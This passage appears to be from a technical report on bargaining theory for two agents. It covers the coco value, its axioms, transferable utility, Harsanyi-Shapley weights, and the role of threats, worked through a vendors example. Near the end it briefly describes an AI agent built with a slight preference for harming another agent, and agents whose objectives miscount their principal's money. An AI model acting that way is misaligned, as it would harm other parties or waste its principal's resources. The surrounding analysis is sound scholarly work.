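The first term is a *team game*, in which both agents always get the same payoff, and the second is a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value, is the largest payoff in the team game plus the minimax value of the zero-sum game.

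| Cell | Original payoffs | Team game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 20, 40 | 30, 30 | −10, 10 |
| AB | 40, 200 | 120, 120 | −80, 80 |
| BA | 100, 80 | 90, 90 | 10, −10 |
| BB | 50, 100 | 75, 75 | −25, 25 |

The best cell in the team game is AB, which gives each seller 120. In the zero-sum game, the beach is the dominant choice for both sellers, so the minimax value is (−25, 25). The coco value is (120, 120) + (−25, 25) = (95, 145).

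The sellers reach this outcome by playing AB and having Agent 2 pay Agent 1 $55. We can think of the $55 as two transfers. Agent 2 first pays $80, which leaves both sellers with $120 and makes up for Agent 1's smaller crowd and lower margin. Agent 1 then returns $25 to compensate Agent 2 for accepting an equal split despite its stronger position. Compared with BB, $10 of the payment covers what Agent 1 loses by leaving the beach, and the other $45 is its half of the surplus.

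If two agents always have the same payoff, the zero-sum part disappears and the coco value is the best payoff they can get. In a zero-sum game, the team part disappears and the coco value is the minimax value. According to Kohlberg and Neyman, Lloyd Shapley gave the formula in lecture notes in 1984, and Kalai and Kalai discovered it independently.

The competitive part can reveal an inequality that is hard to see in the original payoffs. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, an earlier version of their article, give this example:

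| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Agent 1: bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The coco value is (2, 1), an unequal split of the largest total, 3. Agent 1 gets more because it can finish 1 ahead of Agent 2 by playing top, whatever Agent 2 does, and Agent 2 has no action that secures a similar lead. The split is unequal even though the set of available payoff pairs is symmetric and each agent can guarantee itself an average of exactly 0, which would suggest an equal split.

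### Computing the value, and the least an agent can get

To compute the coco value, we first find the cell with the largest total. The minimax value then takes one *linear program*, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. We choose a probability p_i for each of Agent 1's actions i, and a number v, so as to maximise v subject to

Σ_i p_i × (A_ij − B_ij)/2 ≥ v for each of Agent 2's actions j.

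If Agent 1 goes to the beach with probability q, the two constraints in the vendors game are −10 + 20q ≥ v and −80 + 55q ≥ v. The best choice is q = 1, which gives v = −25.

Standard algorithms solve such programs in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Finding a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is "PPAD complete" even with two players (Rong and Halpern 2018, *Cooperative Equilibrium*), which means nobody knows a comparably fast general method.

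The coco value also never gives an agent less than its maximin payoff. We can show this with a two-player version of Kohlberg and Neyman's proof. Suppose Agent 1 uses its maximin strategy as its threat, and Agent 2 replies with whatever minimises Agent 1's lead. Let their average payoffs be x and y. The value of the contest, δ, is at least x − y, because Agent 1's maximin strategy secures at least this lead. The largest total, s, is at least x + y. Adding these inequalities gives s + δ ≥ 2x, so Agent 1's coco value is at least x, which is at least its maximin payoff. The same argument works for Agent 2.

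### Why the earlier solutions coincide

Kalai and Kalai point out that several earlier solutions with variable threats give the same result as the coco value when utility is transferable and both agents know all the payoffs. In three of these, the agents first choose threats, which set a disagreement point, and a bargaining rule then turns that point into an agreement. Kalai and Kalai report that Nash used his own bargaining rule for the second step in 1953, Howard Raiffa used the egalitarian rule the same year, and Kalai and Robert Rosenthal used the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in 1978.

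On a frontier where each dollar one agent gains costs the other exactly one dollar, all three rules split the surplus equally, whatever the threats. In all three models, the agents therefore compete over the difference between their payoffs if the threats are carried out, so they choose the same threats and get the same result. If the frontier is curved, the rules can divide the surplus differently, which can also change which threats are worth making.

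In his 1960 doctoral thesis, the economist Reinhard Selten instead stated axioms for games played as a sequence of moves. His value agrees with the others here.

Kalai and Kalai call the agreement more than a coincidence. But it is weaker evidence for the coco value than four independent arguments would be, because three of the solutions become the same procedure once utility is transferable.

### Kalai and Kalai's axioms

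The axioms behind the three two-step solutions concern only the bargaining rule in the second step, whereas Kalai and Kalai state axioms about the whole game. They define a *value* as a function that assigns a pair of payoffs to every finite two-player game with transferable utility, and require it to satisfy six conditions.

| Axiom | What it requires | Needed if neither agent has private information? |
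|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | The two agents' values add up to the largest possible total. | Yes |
| Shift invariance | Adding a constant to one agent's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to its value and leaves the other's unchanged. | Yes |
| Monotonicity in actions | Removing one of an agent's actions never raises its value. | Yes |
| Payoff dominance | An agent that gets more than the other in every cell has at least as high a value. | Yes |
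| Invariance to redundant strategies | Removing an action that is equivalent to some mixture of the agent's other actions changes neither value. | Yes |
| Monotonicity in information | Giving an agent less information never raises its value. | No |

The coco value is the only value that satisfies all six. If neither agent has private information, the first five are enough.

Payoff dominance rules out unequal weights. Kalai and Kalai consider a variant that divides the largest total in the proportions w and 1 − w and adjusts the zero-sum part to match. With w = 3/4, Agent 1 would get three quarters of the $90 surplus in the vendors game, for an outcome of (117.50, 122.50). But in a game where Agent 1 chooses whether both agents get 1 or both get 0, the variant can give Agent 1 anything from half of the total of 2 to all of it, depending on w, even though the agents' payoffs are equal in both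 cells. Giving a more patient agent a larger share, as in the weighted Nash solution, would therefore mean giving up payoff dominance.

### Why no other value satisfies the axioms

The uniqueness proof for games without private information is short enough to follow on the vendors game. Take any value that satisfies the first five axioms. Subtract 95 from each of Agent 1's payoffs and 145 from each of Agent 2's:

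| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | −75, −105 | −55, 55 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 5, −65 | −45, −45 |

In this new game, the largest total and the value of the contest over the lead are both 0, so the coco value is (0, 0). By shift invariance, we only need to show that our value is also (0, 0) here.

If Agent 2 gains an extra action, "stop", which gives both agents 0 whatever Agent 1 does, the largest total does not change. By monotonicity in actions, Agent 2's value cannot fall. By efficiency, the two values still add up to 0, so Agent 1's value cannot rise.

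Next, we remove all of Agent 1's actions except its best strategy in the contest over the lead, which is the beach. By monotonicity, this cannot raise Agent 1's value either. (If the best strategy were a mixture, we would first add it as a single action, which changes nothing because it is redundant.) The remaining payoffs are (5, −65), (−45, −45) and, if Agent 2 stops, (0, 0).

Agent 1 never gets less than Agent 2 in this reduced game. Payoff dominance applies only if Agent 1 always gets strictly more, so we raise all its payoffs by a tiny amount, apply the axiom, and use shift invariance to undo the change. Since the amount can be as small as we like, Agent 1's value must be at least as high as Agent 2's. The two values add up to 0, so Agent 1's is at least 0. We needed the "stop" action because without it, the largest total in the reduced game would be −60, and we could conclude only that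 Agent 1 gets at least −30.

Agent 1's value did not rise at any step, so it was at least 0 before we changed the actions. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that Agent 2's value was also at least 0. Since the two values add up to 0, both are exactly 0.

### What a new capability is worth

Monotonicity in actions means that an agent is never worse off for having more options. Suppose Agent 1 loses its permit for the beach. AB is still the best plan and still makes $240, but Agent 1 no longer has a good alternative to the airport. Agent 2 can now secure a lead of $160, so the coco value is (40, 200) and Agent 1 receives no payment. So access to the beach is worth $55 a day to Agent 1, even though it never goes there under the agreement.

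One agent's new capability can still make the other worse off. If Agent 2 were the one without a permit, the coco value would be (100, 80). With the permit, Agent 2's value is $65 higher and Agent 1's is $5 lower.

Kalai and Kalai also consider an outside option. Suppose a manufacturer can make an item for $20 and a distributor can resell it for $100. If they have no alternative, each gets half of the $80 profit. If an outside buyer offers the manufacturer $60, the manufacturer could earn $40 without the distributor, who would earn nothing. The coco value then gives the manufacturer $60 and the distributor $20. Between $20 and $100, each extra dollar in the outside offer moves 50 cents from the distributor to the manufacturer.

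To defend monotonicity in actions, Kalai and Kalai describe two neighbours, Agents 1 and 2, who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. The coco value is (3, 3), so one neighbour waters and receives a payment of 2. If Agent 2's sprinkler breaks, Agent 1 would water the lawn even without a payment, since it prefers 1 to 0, and the result would be (1, 5). A rule that accepted this result would reward Agent 2 for having a broken sprinkler and give both neighbours a reason to break their own first. The coco value avoids this because it remains (3, 3) after the sprinkler breaks.

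But Agent 2 then gets 3, when it could have had 5 by refusing to negotiate and letting Agent 1 act in its own interest. The guarantee we proved earlier covers only Agent 2's maximin payoff, which is 0 because Agent 1 could leave the lawn dry, though this would lower its own payoff. People disagree about whether Agent 1 should be paid for not doing this.

More information never lowers an agent's own value. In the version of the vendors game with uncertain weather, the coco value gives Agent 1 $95 and Agent 2 $145 if neither knows the weather in advance. If only Agent 1 knows it, Agent 1's value rises to $115 and Agent 2's stays the same. If only Agent 2 knows it, Agent 2's value rises to $175 and Agent 1's falls to $85.

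### Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms

Kohlberg and Neyman derive the same value from different axioms, which also work for more than two players. They keep efficiency and add three conditions modelled on Shapley's. *Symmetry* requires that players with identical payoffs and interchangeable strategies have the same value. The *null player* axiom gives a value of zero to a player whose payoff is always zero and whose actions affect nobody. *Additivity* requires that if the players play two unrelated games side by side, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

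The final axiom, *balanced threats*, is new. For two players, it requires that if the largest total is zero and neither player can secure a lead over the other, both have a value of zero.

The proof relies on cancellation. For any game, there is a second game that cancels its largest total, s, and its lead, δ, when the two are played side by side. The balanced threats axiom gives both players a value of zero in the combined game. Additivity then implies that their values in the original game are the negatives of their values in the second game. Two games with the same s and δ can share a cancelling game, so they must have the same value. It is then enough to find the values of a few simple games, which the other axioms determine.

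In their 2017 version, Kohlberg and Neyman relate the two sets of axioms by noting that shift invariance is a special case of additivity, in which one of the two games has fixed payoffs. Payoff dominance, however, becomes unreasonable with more than two players. Suppose one of four players chooses between giving everyone 1 and giving itself −1 and the other three 0. It never gets more than anyone else, but its value is 1.25 and theirs are about 0.92, because its threat affects three players at once.

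Additivity also lets two agents who deal with each other on several unrelated matters settle each one separately. If the two vendors also shared the lawn, their combined coco value would be (98, 148), whether they negotiated over everything at once or one game at a time.

### Rong and Halpern's cooperative equilibrium

Rong and Halpern began with a different question, how to predict the cooperation people show in games like the prisoner's dilemma. For each agent, they find the best payoff it could get if the other always replied with a best response. In the symmetric dilemma from the start of this report, the best response is always to defect, so this benchmark is 4 for each agent. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 10, which is 6 above the benchmark. A *max-perfect cooperative equilibrium*, or M-PCE, is a pair of strategies that maximizes the smaller of the two agents' margins over their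 benchmarks. In this game, the M-PCE is mutual cooperation.

To compare this idea with the coco value, Rong and Halpern add side payments to the game. Each agent can propose a plan, a transfer, and a fallback action. If the agents propose the same plan and transfer, the deal takes effect. Otherwise, each plays its fallback.

An agent's benchmark is now the largest total minus the other agent's maximin payoff, since it can offer a deal that leaves the other no better off than it could guarantee by itself. For the vendors, the benchmarks are $140 and $190. These add up to $330, but only $240 is available, so the best the sellers can do is to fall short by $45 each. The result is (95, 145) again. In general, if m1 and m2 are the maximin payoffs, the M-PCE value is

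(s/2 + (m1 − m2)/2, s/2 − (m1 − m2)/2).

The coco formula uses δ in place of m1 − m2. The two values are equal in symmetric games, in team games, and in games where the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every cell.

They can differ because δ comes from a single contest, while m1 and m2 come from two separate ones. For two agents, the M-PCE formula is the same as that of an older value based on Shapley's work, which both Kalai and Kalai and Kohlberg and Neyman criticise. Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate the problem with this game:

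| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: top** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Agent 1: bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 can guarantee itself 1 by playing top. Agent 2 can guarantee itself only 0, because Agent 1 might play bottom. The M-PCE formula gives (3.5, 2.5). This value counts both Agent 1's safe payoff from the top row and its threat from the bottom row, although Agent 1 cannot play both. The coco value is (3, 3). If Agent 1's payoff from bottom against left falls by 1, the coco value moves to (2.5, 3.5), because carrying out the threat now hurts Agent 1 more, but the M-PCE value does not change.

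The difference also matters for firms with unequal costs, another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples. Suppose two firms collude in a market where the price is 10 minus their total output, and their costs per unit are 2 and 4. Their combined profit is highest, at 16, if the lower-cost firm produces everything. Either firm could flood the market, so neither can guarantee itself any profit, and a formula based on maximin payoffs gives each 8. The coco value gives 11.5 to the lower-cost firm and 4.5 to the other, because a price war hurts the higher-cost firm more.

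Rong and Halpern trace the disagreement to a single axiom, payoff dominance. The M-PCE value satisfies the other four of Kalai and Kalai's axioms for games without private information, but it replaces payoff dominance with *minimax dominance*, which requires that an agent whose maximin payoff is at least as high as the other's also has at least as high a value. Efficiency, shift invariance and minimax dominance together determine the M-PCE value.

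For example, suppose Agent 1 has no choice to make, and Agent 2 chooses between (3, 2) and (1, 0). Agent 1 is 1 ahead either way, so the coco value is (3, 2) and neither agent pays. But Agent 2 can guarantee itself 2, while Agent 1 is guaranteed only 1. The M-PCE value is therefore (2, 3), and Agent 1 has to pay Agent 2 not to take an action that would lower both their payoffs by 2.

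## When is utility transferable, and what is left when it is not?

The equal split of the sellers' $90 surplus relied on Agent 2 being able to pay Agent 1, and on a dollar being worth as much to the seller who receives it as to the one who pays it. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, treat these as separate assumptions, either of which can hold without the other. The rules of the game determine whether agents can pay each other, while transferable utility is a condition on each agent's preferences.

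### The conditions

With transferable utility, each agent's utility has the form

U(x, m) = u(x) + m,

where x is the outcome of the game and m is the money the agent receives, which is negative if it pays. The difference u(x) − u(y) is then the most the agent would pay to get x instead of y. Only money passes from one agent to the other, not utility itself.

For this to work, both agents must value the same resource. Kaneko and Wooders describe money as purchasing power in the world outside the game. If Agent 2 could offer only vouchers that Agent 1 could not spend, no number of them would make up for the $10 a day that Agent 1 loses by staying at the airport.

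Each agent's utility must also be linear in the resource. The agent would then pay the same amount for an outcome however much money it already has, and would be indifferent between a coin toss over two sums and their average for certain. Kaneko and Wooders consider this a reasonable approximation if payments are small relative to income and the game recurs, because an agent that can borrow and save then cares mainly about its average income.

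If Agent 1's utility is instead the square root of its income for the day, the sellers should still play AB, which gives them the most money to share. But each extra dollar is worth less to Agent 1 than the one before, so the frontier of utilities is curved and the bargaining rules no longer give the same split. With BB as the disagreement point, Agent 1 gets about $91.80 under the Nash solution and $92.20 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, instead of $95 under both.

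Linearity does not fix each agent's unit of utility, so the agents need a common one. They can get it by measuring their payoffs in the resource they pay with. If they mixed units, as when we recorded Agent 2's payoffs in tens of dollars, the coco formula would choose BA over AB, and they would lose $60 a day. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, stresses that a shared currency does not make the agents' utilities comparable. The coco value gives each seller a gain of $45, but they may not benefit equally.

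The payer must also have enough of the resource. The formula above puts no lower limit on m, but real agents have budgets. Agent 2 needs $55 a day to deliver the coco value. It can pay this from the $200 it earns at the beach if Agent 1 will wait until the end of the day.

Finally, the agents need a way to pay each other and permission to use it. Kaneko and Wooders give an example in which three voters choose between two options. The first is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3. The second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If the voters can pay each other, they can choose the first option and split its total of 20 as (5, 5, 10). If the rules forbid payments, the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15), even if every voter's utility is linear in money.

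### What could AI agents pay with?

An AI agent that acts for a person or company, its *principal*, might pay with the principal's money, but the agent's objective may not count that money as the principal does. Suppose Agent 2's objective counts its profit from sales but not what it spends from an expense account. It would then be willing to pay $150 to have the beach to itself, which would leave its principal with $50, half of what the principal would get with no agreement. If Agent 1's objective counted only profit from sales, it would refuse to stay at the airport for any payment, even one its principal would welcome. A payment transfers utility between the principals as the theory assumes only if each agent's objective gives a dollar paid or received the same weight as a dollar of profit from sales.

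Agents could also compensate each other with computing time. Suppose the sellers cannot exchange money, and an hour of computing time is worth $10 to Agent 1 and $5 to Agent 2, however many hours they have. Measured in hours, BB is worth (5, 20) and AB is worth (4, 40), so the surplus is 19 hours. An equal split gives each agent 9.5 hours, which is worth $95 to Agent 1 and $47.50 to Agent 2. The choice of resource therefore determines what counts as an equal gain. If Agent 1 could use only three hours a day, further hours would be worthless to it, which would restrict the agreement much as a limit on Agent 2's budget would.

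Task credit, the points an organisation awards its agents for completed work, is a resource only if the agents' objectives reward it. If both agents work for the same organisation, transferring credit changes their scores but does not by itself make the organisation richer or poorer. The transfer may still be useful if it leads an agent to accept the plan that earns the organisation the most.

### What payments are worth to the vendors

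The sellers earn a total of $210 under the coin toss between AB and BA and $240 under the coco value, and Agent 1 gets $25 of the extra $30. The loss without payments comes from the days when the sellers play BA, which earns them $60 less than AB. Across the individually rational lotteries, the average loss ranges from $10 a day at (50, 180) to $50 at (90, 100).

Shubik describes a similar problem in which two people jointly inherit a painting worth 100 to one and 80 to the other. They can't sell it, and neither can afford to buy the other out. A coin toss is worth 50 to the first heir and 40 to the second. A lottery that gives the first heir a 4/9 chance equalises their expected gains at about 44.4 each. With enough money, the first heir could keep the painting and pay the second 50, leaving each with 50. A lottery lets them share something indivisible, but sometimes the person who values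 it less wins.

A limit on payments causes a smaller loss of the same kind. Suppose Agent 2 can pay at most $30 a day. If the sellers play AB and Agent 2 pays the full $30, their payoffs are (70, 170), which leaves Agent 1 $25 short of its coco value. Agent 1 can make up the difference only by sometimes having the beach to itself, and each dollar it gains this way costs Agent 2 two dollars. To give Agent 1 its $95, the sellers would have to play BA on five days out of twelve, with Agent 2 still paying $30 every day. Agent 2 would then get $120 instead of $145. So if payments are limited, the agents should not simply keep one agent's coco payoff and let the other absorb the loss.

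### Using weights instead of payments

In the 1960s, John Harsanyi and Lloyd Shapley developed a general method for games without transfers. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), Shapley accepts an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the agents' utilities makes it both efficient (it maximises the sum of the scaled payoffs) and equitable (it divides the gains fairly on the same scale).

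For two agents, we multiply each agent's payoffs by a positive weight and solve the rescaled game with the coco formula, as if payments were possible. We then divide the results by the weights to return to the original units. Usually the agents could reach these payoffs only if one paid the other, so we keep only the weights for which no payment is needed.

In the vendors game, a weight of 2 for Agent 1 and 1 for Agent 2 gives this table:

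| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 40, 40 | 80, 200 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 200, 80 | 100, 100 |

The game is now symmetric. Its largest total payoff is 280, at both AB and BA, and neither agent can guarantee itself a higher payoff than the other, so each gets 140. Dividing Agent 1's payoff by 2 gives (70, 140) in dollars, which the agents can achieve by tossing a coin between AB and BA.

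No other ratio of weights works. If Agent 1's weight is less than twice Agent 2's, the method requires Agent 2 to pay, and if it is more than twice, Agent 1 has to pay. For example, equal weights give the ordinary coco value, (95, 145), which requires a payment from Agent 2. With weights of 3 and 1, the best plan is BA, and the method gives about (71.7, 165) in dollars. Agent 1 earns $100 at BA, so it would have to pay some of this to Agent 2.

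The weights work because they match the rate at which the agents can trade payoffs along the frontier. Suppose that at the Nash solution, an extra dollar for Agent 1 costs Agent 2 c dollars. A small move along the frontier from there leaves the product of the gains almost unchanged, so Agent 2's gain must be c times Agent 1's. Giving Agent 1 a weight of c and Agent 2 a weight of 1 then meets Shapley's two requirements, because the weighted gains are equal and no plan has a higher weighted total. With a fixed disagreement point, the method therefore gives the Nash solution for any two-player bargaining problem.

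The same calculation works when payments are limited. The table shows the Nash solution for different limits on what Agent 2 can pay per day, with (50, 100) as the disagreement point. Agent 2's weight is always 1.

| Agent 2's payment limit | Payoffs | Total | Agent 1's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 70, 140 | 210 | 2 |
| $30 | 77.5, 155 | 232.5 | 2 |
| $40 | 80, 160 | 240 | 2 |
| $50 | 90, 150 | 240 | 1.25 |
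| $55 or more | 95, 145 | 240 | 1 |

Agent 2 does best when it can pay at most $40. It then gets $160, $15 more than it would get with no limit. Below $40, raising the limit lets the sellers replace some days at BA with payments, and both gain. At $40 they already play AB every day, so a higher limit only allows a larger payment to Agent 1. A principal could therefore benefit from capping what its agent can spend, provided the other side believes the cap is real.

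### When rescaling removes the asymmetry

Doubling Agent 1's payoffs made the game symmetric, just as counting customers instead of dollars did earlier. So if the sellers have no common unit, we cannot use the claim that Agent 2 earns twice as much per customer to decide how they should divide the gains.

If dollars are a common unit, the difference between the agents' gains is meaningful. At (70, 140), Agent 2 gains $40 and Agent 1 only $20, so Agent 1 can reasonably object. The egalitarian solution, (76.7, 126.7), equalizes the gains, but it requires a rate of exchange between the two agents' utilities. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that egalitarian solutions respond consistently to rescaling only if everyone's payoffs are rescaled by the same factor.

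Some asymmetries remain however we rescale the agents' utilities, because rescaling cannot change how an agent ranks outcomes. In the skewed prisoner's dilemma from the first section, Agent 1 prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and Agent 2 prefers the reverse.

Harsanyi and Shapley's method produces a rate of exchange, but only as part of the answer. Shapley calls comparisons of utility between people a "nonbasic, derivative concept" that still has a proper role in theories of bargaining. In the vendors game, Agent 1's weight is 2 because the available lotteries cost Agent 2 two dollars for each dollar they give Agent 1, not because Agent 1 needs the money more. Kaneko and Wooders find the weighted game difficult to interpret in terms of utility theory, and the payment limits illustrate why. When Agent 2's limit rises from $40 to $55, Agent 1's weight falls from 2 to 1, although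 neither agent's preferences have changed.

### Does the method always give one answer?

If two agents can use lotteries, have a fixed disagreement point, and have some plan that benefits both, the Nash solution gives exactly one pair of payoffs. This remains true when the agents choose their threats, as in Nash's 1953 model.

With three or more agents, there can be several answers. Kaneko and Wooders report that Shapley proved his version always has at least one solution, but that it may have more. Shapley's and Harsanyi's versions can also give different results. According to Hart, Harsanyi's version gives the smaller groups that agents could form as much importance as the whole group, while Shapley's gives the whole group a more prominent role. With two agents, the only smaller groups are the individual agents, so this difference does not arise, and both versions reduce to the Nash solution.

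Some solutions may also be *degenerate*, meaning that an agent has a weight of zero. *λ-transfer and Harsanyi NTU values* (1991) examines these cases for both versions, and whether the solutions are individually rational. A zero weight is impossible in the vendors game. If Agent 1's weight were 0 and Agent 2's were 1, the coco formula would give Agent 1 a weighted payoff of 50, but a weight of 0 makes any weighted payoff 0.

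The versions for larger groups have also been controversial. Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, gave examples where he found the results of both Shapley's and Harsanyi's versions highly counterintuitive. Hart, in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, responded that the debate had dealt almost entirely with Shapley's version, and worked out Harsanyi's solution for the same examples.

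The older dispute over irrelevant alternatives still matters when there are only two agents, although that one does not. Hart's survey lists six axioms that Robert Aumann used to characterise Shapley's version, including independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anyone who rejects the Nash solution because it ignores what an agent could have had will object to the weighting method for the same reason.

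## Should an agent gain from its power to harm the other?

In the vendors game, each seller's best threat was also its dominant action. In other games, an agent may have an action it would take only to hurt the other, and the rules for dividing the gains differ on whether having such an action should increase the agent's share.

### Threats that nobody carries out

As Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, the agents in Nash's variable-threat model commit to their threats without knowing each other's choice. The threats set the disagreement point, so each agent chooses the threat that leads to the best agreement for itself, even when another action would give it a higher payoff if the talks failed.

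Suppose Agent 2 gets a new option. It can sell at the beach and also destroy $40 of Agent 1's payoff, say by placing fake orders, at no cost to itself.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: B and destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 | 0, 200 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 | 10, 100 |

The best plan is still AB, with a total of $240. But in the contest over the lead, Agent 2 now goes to the beach and destroys, and Agent 1's best reply is still the beach. Agent 1's lead falls from −50 to −90, so the coco value changes from (95, 145) to (75, 165). The side payment to Agent 1 drops from $55 to $35, although Agent 2 never uses its option to destroy. Agent 2 would gain another 50 cents for each further dollar it could destroy.

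Threats also work when the sellers cannot pay each other. On the frontier of lotteries between AB and BA, Agent 1's expected payoff under the Nash solution is 70 + (2·d1 − d2)/4, where (d1, d2) is the disagreement point. Without the new option, the disagreement point is (50, 100) and the expected payoffs are (70, 140). With it, the disagreement point is (10, 100) and the expected payoffs are (50, 180). Agent 1 then gets only what it would have earned without negotiating, if Agent 2 had sold hot dogs.

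### Threats that cost something

Now suppose that destroying $40 of Agent 1's payoff costs Agent 2 $30. If both sellers are at the beach and Agent 2 carries out the threat, they get (10, 70). Agent 1's lead is −60, and the coco value is (90, 150). The option raises Agent 2's share by only $5, half the difference between the harm and its cost. If the cost were $60, the threat would hurt Agent 2 more than Agent 1, and the coco value would return to (95, 145). Kohlberg and Neyman consider this accounting for the costs that "spoilers" impose on themselves a salient feature of the value.

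A competing rule gives each agent its maximin payoff plus an equal share of the remaining surplus. For two agents, this is the same formula as Rong and Halpern's M-PCE value. Kalai and Kalai trace the approach to work by Robert Aumann in 1961 and credit Luisa Carpente and three colleagues with an axiomatic treatment in 2005 and 2006. The destructive option lowers Agent 1's maximin payoff from $50 to $10, while Agent 2's stays at $100. The surplus is therefore $130, so Agent 1 receives $75 and Agent 2 receives $165.

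This rule gives (75, 165) whether destruction costs Agent 2 nothing, $30 or $60, because that cost affects neither agent's maximin payoff. Agent 1's maximin payoff reflects the worst Agent 2 could do, and Agent 2's comes from an action that destroys nothing. Kalai and Kalai object that the rule therefore rewards threats that are not credible. Under their payoff dominance axiom, an agent cannot profit from a threat that always leaves it worse off than its victim.

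### The case for counting threats

One argument is that self-interested agents will use threats whether or not an arbitrator approves. Abreu and Pearce model two impatient agents who play the same game in every period while they bargain over a binding contract for the future. If both are known to be rational, a folk theorem applies and almost any efficient division can result. The model then adds a small chance that either agent is stubborn and follows a fixed plan. A rational agent starts by imitating a stubborn one, and each waits for the other to give in.

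As the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, the agents' payoffs approach those of Nash's threat model. An agent can get nearly its payoff under that model by always demanding that payoff and carrying out its threat until the other accepts. In the vendors game without side payments, Agent 2 would demand $180 a day and destroy $40 of Agent 1's earnings every day until Agent 1 agreed.

An old worry about Nash's model is that an agent may not want to carry out its threat once talks have failed. Abreu and Pearce's later article, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, finds that enforcing threats is much less problematic when the game repeats. An agent that harms the other while waiting can still gain, because the other may yet concede. However, these results depend on binding contracts, and they predict what agents will accept without showing that it is fair.

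Kalai and Kalai make a different argument, that refusing to reward threats can reward another kind of commitment. In their lawn example, Agent 2, whose sprinkler is broken, could refuse to negotiate, and the outcome would be (1, 5). But Agent 1 could walk away first, leaving its gardener an irrevocable instruction to water only if Agent 2 pays 4. The outcome would then be (5, 1). Kalai and Kalai see the coco value, (3, 3), as a balance between these contradictory commitments.

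They concede that the balance isn't always appropriate. If Agent 1 owns the lawn and Agent 2 merely enjoys looking at it, it may seem unfair for Agent 1 to demand payment for watering its own grass. The payoffs are the same in both stories, so a rule based only on payoffs gives the same result for both.

### The case against

The main objection to the coco value is that it encourages agents to develop ways of hurting each other. In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor considers this acceptable when two vendors are squabbling over a beach but serious in richer environments, where agents can invent much worse threats.

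Suppose that either seller can pay $10 a day for the power to destroy $40 of the other's payoff. Under the coco value, this power brings its owner $20 a day before that cost, whether or not the other seller has it too, so both buy it. Their threats cancel out, which leaves their payoffs at (95, 145) before the cost and (85, 135) after it. Both would be better off if neither had bought the power, so the coco value has created a new prisoner's dilemma.

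Negotiations may also fail for reasons neither agent foresaw, such as a communication error. An agent that has committed to a destructive threat must then carry it out, and both agents may lose heavily. Diffractor points out that if negotiations sometimes broke down, an agent would wish it had committed to a fallback that served its own interests.

Only the coco value satisfies all of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, so a rule that ignores costless threats must violate at least one of them. Diffractor identifies monotonicity in actions as the axiom to drop, and illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. If one car has no steering wheel through no fault of its driver, the other driver should swerve. If the first driver had a steering wheel, the other could reasonably ask that they take turns swerving, so the extra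 option would make the first driver worse off.

### A fallback that both agents would accept

Diffractor's earlier proposal keeps the equal split but changes the disagreement point. The agents fall back on a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random device tells each agent what to do and neither can gain by disobeying if the other obeys. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' actions are not correlated. There are fast general methods for finding a correlated equilibrium, but not for finding a Nash equilibrium.

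In the original vendors game, going to the beach is each seller's dominant action, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to go there. This makes the fallback (50, 100), and the equal split gives (95, 145). If destruction lowers Agent 2's own payoff at all, Agent 2 would never choose it in a fallback of this kind, so the result does not change.

But if destruction is free, Agent 2 is indifferent between selling peacefully and selling destructively. Any mixture of the two is a correlated equilibrium when both sellers are at the beach, so Agent 1's fallback payoff can be anything from $10 to $50, and the final division anything from (75, 165) to (95, 145). The proposal therefore fails to give a unique answer in the case it was meant to resolve. Diffractor acknowledges that there are often many possible fallbacks, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two players.

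A tiny change in preferences can also change the result sharply. If Agent 2 gained one cent from destroying $40 of Agent 1's payoff, destruction would be its only best reply, and the division would be (75, 165) to within a cent. A commenter on the post argued that agents would have an incentive to alter their preferences before bargaining to move the equilibrium closer to their best threat. A principal who designs an AI agent could do this by giving it a slight preference for harming the other agent.

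The same reader questioned whether we can dismiss a threat merely because the agent would not want to carry it out. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance may do best to include the threat, because doing so brings it a better agreement. The reader suggested basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when talks fail, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that agents avoid.

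### The ROSE value when only one agent can act

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value* ("random-order surplus extraction"), which replaces the contest over the lead. We start with the case where one agent can act and the other can only pay.

Suppose Agent 1 has committed to the beach. Agent 2 can go to the airport for (100, 80), share the beach for (50, 100), or share the beach and use its destructive option for (10, 100). The airport gives the largest total, $180, but Agent 2 earns $20 more at the beach. Under the ROSE value, Agent 1 pays Agent 2 $20 to go to the airport, and they end with (80, 100). Agent 2 gets what it could earn by acting in its own interest, and Agent 1 keeps the rest. The coco value would be (45, 135), or (65, 115) without the destructive option.

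The ROSE value is the only division that meets five conditions in this one-sided case:

- The agents reach the largest total.
- Each agent gets at least its maximin payoff.
- Adding redundant actions changes nothing.
- The agent that can act never loses by having more options.
- Costless power to destroy payoffs changes nothing.

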